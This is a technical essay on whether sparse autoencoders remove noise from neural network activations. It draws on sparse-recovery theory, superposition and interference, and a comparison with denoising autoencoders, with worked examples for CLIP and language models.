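Fletcher and colleagues study this case. In their model, the signal lies in a subspace spanned by $k$ of the $m$ directions, but which $k$ is unknown. The natural way to estimate the signal is to project the noisy data onto each possible subspace and keep the projection closest to the data. This is harder than projecting onto a known subspace because a wrong subspace can fit the noise well enough to be chosen.

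They illustrate the effect with simulations in four dimensions, where the signal is a multiple of a single dictionary direction. With very little noise, the method picks the right direction and keeps a quarter of the noise energy, which is the $k/d$ share. The advantage fades as the noise grows, and it does so sooner for a dictionary of 80 directions than for one of four, because a large dictionary nearly always has some direction close to the noisy data. At intermediate noise levels, the estimate can be further from the true signal than the noisy data were.

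The threshold from the orthonormal case gives an idea of how the cost grows. One noise coordinate with variance 1 has an average energy of 1, but the largest of $m$ such coordinates has an energy of roughly $2\ln m$. Searching through many candidates tends to turn up the ones where the noise is largest. Choosing among whole subspaces adds a cost of the same form, of order

$$2\,\sigma^2 \ln\binom{m}{k}$$

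where $\binom{m}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ directions from $m$. For 64 out of 49,152 that number has over 200 digits. Its natural logarithm is about 486 (the usual shortcut, $k\ln(em/k)$, gives at most 489), so the cost is around 970 units. The activation contains only 768 units of noise in the first place. A guarantee that the error won't exceed 970 is worthless when doing nothing gives an error of 768.

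Fry's SAE does better by this measure. It used an average of 26 latents out of 65,536 in 1,024 dimensions, which gives a penalty of about 454 units, compared with 1,024 units of noise. The theory therefore at least allows a real reduction in noise for a typical image.

Sparsity alone doesn't prevent a code from copying noise, because a large dictionary offers many sets of directions to choose from. A fixed 64-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space captures 8.3% of pure noise. For 64 directions chosen freely from a dictionary, Fletcher and colleagues derive a lower limit on the fraction of noise left unexplained, which holds for any dictionary of a given size. With 49,152 directions, the limit is about 18%, so a sparse code could in principle reproduce as much as 82% of pure noise. An SAE is unlikely to come near that figure, because it would have to find the best of an astronomical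 number of subsets, and its dictionary must also represent features.

Johnstone's survey gives a similar result by a different argument. An estimate is built by choosing from a redundant dictionary of $m$ directions, with a penalty of slightly more than $2\ln m$ times the noise variance for each direction chosen. Its error is within a factor of roughly $2\ln m$ of the error from the best possible choice. For 49,152 directions, the factor is about 22. It depends on the size of the dictionary, not the dimension of the data, and for some dictionaries no method can improve on it.

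These results describe a trade-off between two kinds of error. Real signals are rarely an exact sum of $k$ dictionary directions, so a larger dictionary or a larger $k$ approximates them better, but it also fits more of the noise. A wide SAE with high explained variance approximates the signal better, but some of the variance it explains may be noise.

### Strong features and small overlaps

The extra error from selecting a subspace is a worst case, which arises when the noise is strong enough to make a wrong subspace fit better than the right one. If the active features are much stronger than the noise, this rarely happens, and the error falls back to roughly the $k/d$ share.

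For a single active feature and a random dictionary, Fletcher and colleagues find a sharp boundary as the dimensions grow. The method almost always selects the right direction when the ratio of signal energy to noise energy is above a critical ratio. Below it, the method almost always selects a wrong direction, and the error can be up to twice the original noise energy. Their formula for the critical ratio can also be evaluated for larger $k$, but their proof that it gives the boundary covers only $k = 1$. With the numbers for CLIP, the formula gives about 4.4.

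If all the variance that the layer 11 SAE missed were noise, CLIP's ratio would be about 4.7. That is almost exactly at the boundary, so the theory doesn't predict either success or failure. The boundary should also be less sharp with 64 active features, because a choice that gets 63 of them right technically selects the wrong subspace but can still produce a good reconstruction.

Overlap between directions is the other condition. The usual measure is the dictionary's coherence $\mu$, the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two of its directions. It is 0 for an orthonormal dictionary and close to 1 if two directions nearly coincide. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, proved that a sparse code can survive noise if

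$$k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

Suppose the noise has length at most $\varepsilon$, and a solver finds the sparsest code $\hat{s}$ whose reconstruction comes within $\delta$ of the noisy data, where $\delta$ is at least $\varepsilon$. Then the error in the code is at most proportional to the noise:

$$\lVert \hat{s} - s \rVert \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon + \delta}{\sqrt{1 - \mu(2k-1)}}$$

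The true signal and the reconstruction are both close to the noisy data, so they are close to each other. Their difference uses at most $2k$ directions, and directions with little overlap can't cancel each other out. A small difference between the signals therefore implies a small difference between their codes.

No SAE of the size used for CLIP can meet the condition with 64 active latents. The Welch bound limits how far apart 49,152 directions can point in 768 dimensions. It implies that the coherence is at least 0.036, so the condition allows at most 14 active latents. A trained dictionary would allow fewer because it has groups of similar features.

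The coherence condition is very conservative, however. Babaie-Zadeh and Jutten (2010), in *On the stable recovery of the sparsest overcomplete representations*, give the example of a dictionary with 1,000 directions in 500 dimensions. A code with up to 250 active entries is guaranteed to be the only one that sparse, but the coherence condition covers only codes with up to 11. They prove that every code in the larger range is also stable. In 768 dimensions, that range could extend to 384 active latents if no set of 768 or fewer directions is linearly dependent. But the bound then has a different constant, which depends on how close the worst group of $2k$ directions is to being linearly dependent. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.99, the error in the code could be ten times the sum $\varepsilon + \delta$ or more.

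If an SAE activates the wrong one of two nearly identical latents, the code is wrong but the reconstruction barely changes. This error matters less for denoising than for interpretation, because it can mislead someone who reads the latents as concepts but probably has little effect on the model's next layer.

These stability theorems limit the error to a multiple of the noise, but that multiple is at least two when $\delta$ equals $\varepsilon$, so none of them guarantees a reduction in noise. Denoising also requires the method to choose the right directions, so that the $k/d$ argument applies. Donoho and colleagues prove results about this too, including one for a greedy method that adds directions one at a time, each time choosing the one that best matches the unexplained remainder. If the overlaps are small and the weakest active feature is strong enough relative to the noise, every direction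 this method chooses belongs to the true signal.

The largest of 49,152 readings of pure noise is roughly 4.6 times the noise's standard deviation, so a feature's reading needs to be well above that to stand out reliably.

Actual performance is often much better than the guarantees, as Donoho and colleagues found when they compared their bounds with typical results on synthetic data. Tseng (2009), in *Further results on stable recovery of sparse overcomplete representations*, tightened those bounds and relaxed their conditions. Fletcher and Ramchandran (2003), in *Estimation error bounds for frame denoising*, point out that bounds valid for every dictionary are generally loose for one designed around a particular kind of signal. A trained SAE is meant to be such a dictionary. So although the classical theory can't be used to show that CLIP's SAEs removed noise, its empty guarantee for CLIP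 is no evidence that they failed to.

All of this assumes the dictionary is known, but an SAE has to learn it. *On the Uniqueness and Stability of Dictionaries for Sparse Representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2019) gives fairly general conditions under which noisy data determine some or all of the original directions, even if the learned dictionary has more directions than the original. This is encouraging for SAEs, because their width is usually a guess. But the result applies to dictionaries that yield the sparsest codes, and SAE training may not find one.

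### The encoder's shortcut

The classical methods solve a new search problem for every input, while an SAE's encoder produces its code in a single pass. Machine-learning researchers call this amortised inference, because computation done once, during training, serves all later inputs. The amortisation gap is the loss of quality compared with solving each problem properly.

The gap can be large even without noise. Suppose 64 features of equal strength are active, all 49,152 directions are random, and the encoder reads each latent by taking the dot product of the activation with that latent's direction. Each reading includes a little interference from every other active feature. For an inactive latent, this interference has a standard deviation of about 0.29 times the strength of one feature. Of the more than 49,000 inactive latents, about 13 would read higher than the full strength of a real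 feature. Interference also pushes about half of the real features below their full strength, so a TopK encoder would pick a good number of wrong latents.

A sparse-coding solver can often avoid these mistakes because it estimates the latents jointly. After attributing part of the activation to one direction, it subtracts that part, which removes the interference from the other readings. O'Neill and colleagues proved in 2024 that a standard SAE encoder is too simple for accurate sparse inference even when exact recovery is possible. They also found that more capable encoders recovered the codes much better with little extra computation.

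Trained encoders are less crude than the one in this calculation, because their reading directions can differ from the dictionary's and their biases can suppress latents that tend to fire by mistake. But some of a real SAE's reconstruction error must still come from the encoder, and that part is neither noise nor a feature missing from the dictionary.

A weak encoder might help with denoising. It can't do the search that would let a sparse code reproduce most of the noise, so it should overfit the noise less than an ideal solver would. Features that only an elaborate solver can find may also be of little use to the network, because the next layer processes the activation with a matrix multiplication and a simple non-linearity of its own.

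### The wrong number of active latents

The example with 100 coordinates, which used a fixed dictionary, showed that keeping too few coordinates is worse than keeping too many. When the dictionary is learned, a low L0 also changes its directions.

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) demonstrate this using artificial activations with known true features. The simplest case has five perpendicular features, with an average of two active at a time. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then set the L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct dictionary, so that any change had to come from the training objective. The SAE moved away from that dictionary. One feature tended to appear with each of the other four, and the latents for those four each gained a component of its direction. When they instead made that feature tend to be absent when the others were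 present, the component was negative.

Squared error can favour latents that mix correlated features. If mountains often appear with snow and the SAE can use only one latent, it lowers its average error by adding some of the mountain feature to the snow latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ran a larger test with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average, and restricted the SAE to five active latents. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features under the same restriction. Training therefore favoured the wrong dictionary, and a researcher who compared the two by reconstruction alone would have chosen it too.

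These activations contained no noise, yet the SAE with too low an L0 still had a substantial reconstruction error. The error came from features it left out or estimated incorrectly. If such an SAE changes a model's loss, we can't attribute the change to denoising without further evidence.

An L0 that was too high also caused mixing, but did less damage. With 18 active latents instead of 11, many latents were still correct, while with five, every latent was affected. In real data, the unneeded latents could also fit noise.

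The researchers then looked for the best L0 in two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They measured how strongly the dictionary's directions project onto arbitrary activations. If each latent represents a single feature, most of these projections should be weak. For the layers they tested, both this measure and a test of how well a few latents identify known concepts indicated a best L0 of around 200. Many publicly available SAEs for language models have an L0 below 100. If the estimate is right, those SAEs are probably discarding real features along with any noise.

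The right L0 for CLIP's class token could be quite different, and a single number may not suit every image. A TopK SAE with 64 active latents would use all 64 on a plain photograph with 30 features, leaving 34 to fit noise. On a crowded scene with 100 features, it would have to drop at least 36 of them. A JumpReLU SAE can vary the number of active latents from image to image, and in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data its L0 stayed near the true value of 11 over a wide range of penalty weights.

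## Why a trained model might contain removable noise

Training adjusts every layer of a network to lower its loss. If an activation contained noise that made the predictions worse, training should have made the later layers ignore it or the earlier layers stop producing it. An SAE can therefore lower the loss by removing noise only if training left some of this harmful noise in place.

### What a reconstruction cannot add

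An SAE computes its reconstruction from the activation alone, so the reconstruction can't contain any information about the image or text that the activation lacked. This is a case of the data-processing inequality. If $y$ is the correct answer and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, then

$$I(y;\hat{x}) \le I(y;x)$$

The same holds for losses. Let $L^*(x)$ be the lowest average loss that any function of $x$ could achieve. Since $x$ determines $\hat{x}$, every function of $\hat{x}$ is also a function of $x$, and therefore

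$$L^*(x) \le L^*(\hat{x}) \le L_{\text{SAE}}$$

Substituting the reconstruction can lower the loss only if the intact model's loss is above $L^*(x)$, meaning that its later layers don't make the best possible use of the activation. Those layers are fixed, so there may well be a gap between the two losses. In Prisma's measurements of CLIP the gap is large, since sharpening the model's nearly equal probabilities would alone lower the loss by far more than the SAE did.

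The inequality limits how much information the reconstruction can contain about one input, but the SAE can still use the general statistics of activations, as any denoiser uses the statistics of its data. The SAE for CLIP has about 75 million weights ($2 \times 768 \times 49{,}152$), compared with 88 million parameters in CLIP's entire image encoder. Inserting it adds a large non-linear layer to the model, although that layer was trained only to reconstruct activations.

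A linear correction couldn't help a perfectly trained network in the same way. If the next step multiplies the activation by a matrix $W$, and first multiplying it by another matrix $A$ would lower the loss, training could have achieved the same reduction by changing $W$ to $WA$. This argument nearly applies after CLIP's layer 11, where only a normalisation step and a linear projection remain. If that projection were the best one for the test images, most of the SAE's gain would have to come from its non-linear part, the selection of active latents. But OpenAI didn't train the projection to classify ImageNet, so a linear correction could still help.

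### Features that share directions

Training might leave noise in place because removing it would mean losing useful features stored in superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with small networks trained to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were sparse enough, the networks stored more of them than they had dimensions, despite the resulting interference. With five features and two dimensions, for example, the feature directions formed a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues hypothesise that real networks are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". If so, the clean signal is what the larger network would have computed, and the noise is the difference between that and what the real network computes.

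In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through a one-dimensional case. Two independent features are each present with probability $p$, and the network stores them as $h = f_1 - f_2$. It reads the first as $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\text{ReLU}(-h)$. Both readings are correct unless both features are present, so the expected squared error is $2p^2$. Storing only one feature and always reporting the other as absent gives an error of $p$. If each feature appears on 5% of inputs, sharing the dimension reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005. Training would therefore favour sharing, despite the occasional error.

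An SAE can't repair that mistake, because $h$ is zero whether both features are present or neither is, and no function of $h$ can distinguish the two cases.

Other interference is removable, but how much of it remains depends on whether the network's next step is linear. In the same example, the ReLU readings explain about 95% of each feature's variance when $p$ is 5%. The best linear reading explains only half, however rare the features are. A non-linear filter could therefore help a network that applies a linear step to this activation, but it might barely help one that applies a ReLU.

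The gap between linear and non-linear reading grows with the number of active features. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map that can read back every combination of $k$ active features needs a width that grows almost as $k^2$, while a sparse solver needs a width of order $k \ln(m/k)$, where $m$ is the total number of features. For 64 active features out of 49,152, these expressions give 4,096 for the linear map and 425 for the sparse solver, and CLIP's width of 768 lies between them. The comparison is rough because it ignores constants, and because the lower limit for linear maps concerns the worst case and applies only when $k$ is small compared with $m$. An SAE's encoder is also weaker than a sparse solver.

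To see how large interference might be in a layer like CLIP's, write the activation as $x = Ds + n$ again, where the columns $d_j$ of $D$ are feature directions of length 1. Reading feature $i$ along its own direction gives

$$d_i^\top x \;=\; s_i \;+\; \sum_{j \ne i} (d_i^\top d_j)\, s_j \;+\; d_i^\top n$$

The sum in the middle is the interference. The overlap between two random directions in 768 dimensions has a mean of zero and a variance of $1/768$. If 63 other features are active at strength 1, the sum of their contributions has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{63/768}$, or about 0.29, the figure used earlier to judge an SAE's encoder. The reading of an absent feature will therefore often be around 0.3 or −0.3.

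Evidence from real models partly supports the assumption that directions are random. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) examined the output matrices of four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), where each token in the vocabulary has its own direction. The average squared overlap between these directions was roughly one divided by the model's width, as it would be if they were random. They also fitted the models' losses and found that the part that depends on width is proportional to width to the power of −0.91 ± 0.04. Their theory predicts a power of −1 if interference causes this part of the loss.

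That would mean interference still raises the loss of fully trained models and that only extra width reduces this effect. But the evidence is indirect, because wider models are usually deeper and better in other ways too, and Shi and colleagues caution that measurements of the output matrix don't show what drives the loss in the rest of the network.

### Errors that become part of the activation

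This kind of interference appears when something reads the activation, so it is not a separate component that an SAE could leave out. If $x$ equals $Ds$ exactly and the SAE reconstructs it perfectly, then $\hat{x} = x$, and every later reading contains the same interference. An SAE could reduce the interference by dropping weak features, which would keep them from interfering with readings of strong ones, but it would lose the weak features.

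For an SAE to remove interference without losing features, an earlier layer must have turned it into a real component of the activation. This can happen when a network computes with features in superposition. Suppose an MLP reads a feature as 0.3 when it is absent and acts on that reading. It then writes a small amount of some other feature into the residual stream, where nothing justifies it. Many such errors give an activation of the form

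$$x = D(s + \eta)$$

where $\eta$ contains small false values for a large number of features. If 64 real features have strength 1 and 500 false ones have strength 0.1, and their directions are random, the false ones contribute about 7% of the activation's energy. An SAE that kept the 64 strongest features would discard nearly all of that. Its encoder has to cope with interference as well, so it would make some mistakes of its own.

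*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies how such errors arise and spread. Its features are either present or absent, and the network has to compute the logical AND of every pair. Because one neuron per pair would take far too many neurons, each neuron instead reads a random subset of the features and activates when at least two of them are present. The average activation of the neurons that read both features in a pair shows whether both are present. Other active features sometimes trigger the same neurons, which adds an error, but the error stays small if few features are active and the layer is wide enough.

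A second layer of this kind would start from slightly wrong inputs. Hänni and colleagues note that the error could grow exponentially with depth in a naive stack of such layers. They therefore follow each computing layer with an error-correction layer, which takes features with a small amount of interference and writes them back with less. This doubles the network's depth. An SAE does something similar when it reads each feature, discards the weak readings and rebuilds the activation from the rest.

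The construction shows what weights could do, and its guarantees are meaningful only at enormous widths. The survey by Shi and colleagues also describes a design by Adler and Shavit in which layers with at most two active features can be stacked without error building up, so noise does not have to accumulate.

Whether training produces computation in superposition is disputed even for toy networks. The same survey covers a network with 50 neurons that Braun and colleagues trained to apply ReLU separately to 100 features. It did better than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the others, which looked like computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues then found that the task included an unintended linear mixing of the features, and that the advantage disappeared when they removed it. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a network on the corrected task with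 squared error, it handled only half of the features. It shared its neurons among all 100 only when they used a loss that penalized large errors more heavily.

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study the same problem in the weights. When two layers both hold features in superposition, the matrix between them links every feature in one to every feature in the other, including pairs with no meaningful relation. They call the meaningless links interference weights and describe them as essentially noise, which increases the loss or at best leaves it unchanged. One of their networks stores 100 features in 20 dimensions, so its 10,000 links between features come from a matrix with only 2,000 entries.

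That shortage of entries answers much of the objection from training, because even if the network might do better without a particular link, it can't delete that link without disturbing others it needs. Olah and colleagues present their results as preliminary and ask readers to hold all of them with low confidence. They didn't test whether filtering activations would undo the harm.

### Thresholds inside the network

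A network also has its own non-linear steps, which may remove interference before it raises the loss. For example, a ReLU with a negative bias performs soft thresholding by setting inputs below a threshold to zero and shrinking the rest.

How well a threshold works depends on how many features the layer has to keep apart. If the interference has a standard deviation of 0.29, a threshold of three standard deviations lies at about 0.86. If each of 49,152 features had its own reader with this threshold, about 66 absent features would pass by accident. Only about 44 of the 64 real ones would pass, because interference pushes the others below the threshold. With 5,000 features, about seven absent ones would pass. These figures assume random directions and features of equal strength, and a trained network can improve on both.

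Thresholds are most useful when one feature is present and the other is absent. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) calls this alternating interference. It distinguishes this from simultaneous interference, where both features are present and each distorts the measured strength of the other. If features are independent and each occurs with a small probability $p$, the chance of alternating interference is roughly proportional to $p$, while the chance of simultaneous interference is proportional to $p^2$. Most interference between rare features is therefore alternating, and a threshold can remove it.

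CLIP and GPT-2, however, don't use ReLU. Their MLPs use versions of GELU, a smooth function that turns a reading of −0.3 into about −0.11 instead of zero and keeps more than half of a reading of 0.3. A single GELU neuron therefore filters weak readings poorly, though several together could do better. Small changes to GPT-2's activations also barely affect its output, which Hänni and colleagues regard as weak evidence that the model has a mechanism for correcting errors. If a network corrects its own errors well, an SAE would have less noise to remove.

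This suggests that removing noise should help most in late layers. An error that enters the residual stream early passes through many later MLPs that might filter it out, while one that enters in the last layer passes through none. CLIP's class token fits this pattern, but DINO doesn't, since its largest fall in loss is at layer 7. The pattern in CLIP also isn't specific to noise, because any change to the class token affects the output more directly near the end of the network.

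### Interference that helps

So far, this section has treated interference as noise, which is reasonable if features occur independently. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) show in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that interference can be useful when features are correlated. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each of about 1.6 million Wikipedia passages and trained small autoencoders to compress these lists. The autoencoders gave related words overlapping directions. "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, so the presence of one added to the reading of the other and made it more accurate.

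In the extreme case, where the data vary in no more dimensions than the compressed code has, the best linear autoencoder recovers every feature perfectly. The contribution of the other features is then exactly proportional to the feature itself, so removing it would weaken the signal. The effect was strongest when the compressed code was very small or when training penalised large weights, as language model training usually does. Prieto and colleagues also found that the two mechanisms can work together, with the overlaps providing useful support and a ReLU removing the harmful remainder.

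An SAE that drops a weak "December" latent may therefore also weaken the "Christmas" signal that a later layer reads. That would remove useful information even if the dropped latent had no other role.

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measured how much such overlaps matter in SAEs for a real model. They trained several types of SAE on the residual stream at layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a small language model, with 16,384 latents and about 40 active at a time. For each pair of latents, they multiplied the overlap of the two directions by the average product of the two activations:

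$$I_{ij} = (d_i^\top d_j)\; \mathbb{E}[z_i z_j]$$

Here $z_i$ is the value of latent $i$. A pair with a large overlap contributes nothing if the two latents are never active together. In SAEs with separate encoder and decoder weights, the usual design, the absolute values of these cross terms summed to 40 to 50% of the reconstruction's energy. Positive terms outweighed negative ones, so their net contribution was 15 to 25%.

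For comparison, 40 equally strong latents along random directions would give a total of about 112% and a net contribution of zero. Unequal strengths would lower the total but wouldn't make the net contribution positive. So latents that are active together tend to point in similar directions, as one would expect if many of the overlaps reflect related features. During training, the overlap across the whole dictionary grew, while the interference between latents that were active together fell from an early peak.

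These figures describe the SAE's dictionary, which may differ from the features that Pythia uses. Costa and Tolooshams also stress that the sign of an interaction doesn't indicate whether it helps or harms the model's output. The measurement shows that not all interference is random noise, but it doesn't show how much of the interference an SAE could usefully remove.

### When less noise means a lower loss

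Even a real reduction in noise doesn't guarantee a lower loss, because the later layers are more sensitive to errors in some directions than in others. Let $x_0$ be the clean activation that the model would have without noise, let $n = x - x_0$ be the noise, and let $r = \hat{x} - x_0$ be the error that remains after the SAE. For a small error $\delta$, the loss is approximately

$$\ell(x_0 + \delta) \;\approx\; \ell(x_0) + g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

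The vector $g$ is the gradient of the loss, and the matrix $H$ contains its second derivatives, or curvature. Suppose that $\delta$ averages to zero and is unrelated to $g$ and $H$. The gradient term then vanishes on average. If $\Sigma_n$ and $\Sigma_r$ are the covariance matrices of the two errors and $H$ now stands for the average curvature, the change in loss is

$$L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{intact}} \;\approx\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\operatorname{tr}(H\Sigma_r) - \operatorname{tr}(H\Sigma_n)\big]$$

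Replacing the activations with their sparse reconstruction lowers the loss if $\operatorname{tr}(H\Sigma_r) < \operatorname{tr}(H\Sigma_n)$. Each trace sums the error over all directions, weighting each direction by how sensitive the later layers are to it. SAE training instead weights all directions equally.

The table gives a two-direction example of what can go wrong. The curvature is 10 in the first direction and 0.1 in the second, so $H = \text{diag}(10,\, 0.1)$.

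| | Error variance, sensitive direction | Error variance, insensitive direction | Total error energy | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original noise | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.505 |
| An SAE that helps the wrong direction | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.16 | about 0.75 |
| An SAE that helps the right direction | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.265 |

The first SAE brings the activation closer to the clean signal but raises the loss by almost 0.25, while the second moves it further away but lowers the loss. If an SAE reduced the noise by the same factor in every direction, as the $k/d$ argument would suggest on average, the loss would fall whenever the original noise was raising it.

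The assumption about the gradient is the weakest part of this derivation. An SAE's errors don't average to zero independently of the input. Dropping a feature always removes the same direction, and an L1 penalty always makes latents too small. If these systematic changes happen to point in a direction that lowers the loss, the loss can fall without any reduction in noise. Training limits this somewhat, because each layer adds a bias vector to the residual stream, and in a fully trained network no small change to that bias would lower the average training loss. But on other data, such as ImageNet images for CLIP, a constant shift may still help. Anyone with access to the model could check this by computing the average of $\nabla\ell(x)^\top(\hat{x} - x)$, with the gradient taken at the original activation.

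The formula also makes the objection from training more precise. A model's training loss already includes the term $\frac{1}{2}\operatorname{tr}(H\Sigma_n)$, so training pushes the later layers to become insensitive in directions where the noise is strong. It doesn't push them to become insensitive to the errors of an SAE that is trained later. Suppose training has moved most of the noise in the example to the insensitive direction, with variances of 0.01 and 0.19, so that the noise adds only about 0.06 to the loss. An SAE that halves the total error but spreads the remaining error evenly, with a variance of 0.05 in each direction, raises the added loss to about 0.25.

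Noise along feature directions is the hardest for training to suppress in this way. If an earlier layer adds 0.1 of a feature that isn't present, a later linear step can't filter it out without also weakening its response to the real feature. The two differ only in strength, so separating them requires a threshold. A sparse code provides one, so this is the kind of noise an SAE has the best chance of removing with a net reduction in loss.

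## How sparse autoencoders compare with denoising autoencoders

A denoising autoencoder learns to recover clean data from a deliberately corrupted copy, so its training directly rewards removing noise. An SAE is trained without clean data as a target, and any noise it removes is a by-product of sparsity.

### Training on damaged inputs

Researchers first used autoencoders to remove noise in the 1980s. Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008), in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, turned the idea into a general way of learning features. Each training step has four parts:

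1. Corrupt the clean input $x$ to get $\tilde{x}$. Vincent and colleagues picked a fixed share of the entries at random and set them to zero.
2. Encode $\tilde{x}$ as a code.
3. Decode the code to get an output $r(\tilde{x})$.
4. Measure the error between $r(\tilde{x})$ and the clean $x$, and adjust the weights to reduce it.

Other kinds of damage work too. *A practical tutorial on autoencoders for nonlinear feature fusion* (2018) lists Gaussian noise, which shifts every entry by a random amount, and salt-and-pepper noise, which sets random entries to their minimum or maximum value.

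A denoising autoencoder doesn't need a sparsity constraint to prevent it from simply copying its input, even if its code is wider than the input, because copying would also reproduce the noise added to the input.

Vincent and colleagues used denoising autoencoders to find good starting weights for deep networks, not to clean up images, and after training they gave the autoencoder undamaged data. They also repeated the procedure on each layer's output, so denoising autoencoders were already processing a network's internal activations in 2008. But those networks were still being built, and nobody was substituting the cleaned activations into a finished model.

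### Where the best denoiser moves a point

For Gaussian noise and squared error, there is a formula for what a denoising autoencoder should learn. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, derive it for an autoencoder with unlimited capacity and data. The best output is an average of the clean points that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by how likely each is. If the noise has a small variance $\sigma^2$ in every dimension and the clean data have probability density $p$, this is approximately

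$$r(x) - x \;\approx\; \sigma^2\,\nabla \log p(x)$$

The gradient on the right is called the score. It points in the direction in which the density rises fastest, so the denoiser moves each point towards more probable data, and moves it further when the noise is stronger.

Vincent (2011) had already connected denoising autoencoders with score matching. Hyvärinen, who also devised sparse code shrinkage, published score matching in 2005. It fits a probability model by matching the model's score to that of the data, which avoids calculating the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The original method needs second derivatives of the model's log density, but the denoising version doesn't.

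A one-dimensional example shows the size of the correction. Suppose the clean data follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 4, and the noise has variance 1. The noisy values have variance 5, of which four fifths is signal, so the best output is $0.8x$. The approximation gives $x - x/4 = 0.75x$, which shrinks $x$ a little too much because the noise isn't small. With a noise variance of 0.1, the exact multiplier is 0.976 and the approximate one is 0.975.

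Using the density of the noisy data instead of the clean data removes the discrepancy. The noisy values have variance 5, so their score is $-x/5$, and adding this to $x$ gives exactly $0.8x$. This version, known as Tweedie's formula, holds for Gaussian noise of any size.

The best denoiser in this example reduces the average squared error only from 1 to 0.8. If the values contain no noise, multiplying them by 0.8 adds an error of 0.16. The multiplication helps only if the noise variance is above about 0.44, so a denoiser built for strong noise will damage data that are nearly clean.

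### What the SAE's objective leaves out

SAE training compares the output with the activation $x$ that went in, noise included. Write $x = x_0 + n$ again, for the clean activation plus noise, and suppose that the noise averages to zero and is unrelated to $x_0$. Expanding the squares gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert r(x) - x_0 \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert r(x) - x \rVert^2 + 2\,\mathbb{E}\,[\,n^\top r(x)\,] - \mathbb{E}\,\lVert n \rVert^2$$

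The left-hand side is the error a denoiser should minimise. The first term on the right is the reconstruction error that SAE training minimises. The middle term measures how much of the noise gets into the output, and the SAE's objective does not include it. The last term is the energy of the noise, which no autoencoder can change.

If the SAE copies its input exactly, the first term is zero, the middle term is twice the noise energy, and the error against the clean activation equals the noise energy. An SAE with enough capacity and no limit on active latents would learn to do this. In the one-dimensional example, it would learn to multiply by 1 instead of 0.8.

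Sparsity limits the middle term indirectly. For Gaussian noise, a result by the statistician Charles Stein implies that this term equals $2\sigma^2$ times the average of $\sum_i \partial r_i / \partial x_i$, which adds up how much each output entry changes with its own input entry. The sum is 768 for an exact copy in 768 dimensions. It would be 64 for a TopK SAE that always projected onto the same 64 directions, which gives the $k/d$ share of the noise from the classical argument.

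In practice, a TopK SAE's active latents change from input to input. Its output jumps whenever one latent replaces another, and the derivatives don't capture these jumps. Because the SAE selects its latents from a large dictionary, noise can affect which ones are selected, and more of the noise then reaches the output.

A denoising autoencoder's training discourages the output from following the input in any direction. For small noise, Alain and Bengio show that its training loss is approximately

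$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert r(x) - x \rVert^2 + \sigma^2 \left\lVert \frac{\partial r(x)}{\partial x} \right\rVert_F^2\,\right]$$

where $x$ is now the clean training data. The second term is $\sigma^2$ times the sum of the squares of all the derivatives of the output. If the data vary independently along perpendicular directions, a linear autoencoder minimises this loss by keeping a share $v/(v + \sigma^2)$ of each direction, where $v$ is the data's variance there. With a noise variance of 1, it keeps 99% of a direction with variance 100, 80% of one with variance 4 and 9% of one with variance 0.1. A TopK SAE makes a sharper choice, since it can reproduce only the directions of its active latents and drops the rest.

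The two methods have something in common, however. Alain and Bengio argue informally that any regularizer, including sparsity, makes the output less responsive to the input, while the reconstruction error keeps it responsive wherever the data vary a lot. An SAE should therefore tend to ignore directions in which activations hardly vary. Their theorems cover only denoising autoencoders and the related contractive autoencoders, which explicitly penalise the derivatives. Conversely, *Why Regularized Auto-Encoders learn Sparse Representation?* (2015) argues that training on corrupted inputs can itself produce sparse codes.

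When researchers train a denoising autoencoder, they choose the noise level $\sigma^2$, which determines how strongly it corrects its input. The SAE objective has no noise level to set. Researchers instead choose $k$ or the L1 weight, usually to get good reconstructions from a code that people can interpret. The resulting correction may suit the noise in one layer but be far too strong for the next.

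An SAE can also move an activation to a less probable place. Suppose all activations lie on a circle of radius 1, and an SAE reconstructs each one with a single latent, from seven whose directions are evenly spaced. An activation halfway between two of these directions gets a reconstruction 0.90 from the centre, where no activations lie. A denoiser built for Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would move the same activation by only about 0.005. A small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a probable activation either. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review of the field, warns against equating the two even for denoising autoencoders. This is because the score is zero both at a peak of the density and at the lowest point between two peaks, so a denoiser leaves activations at either place unchanged.

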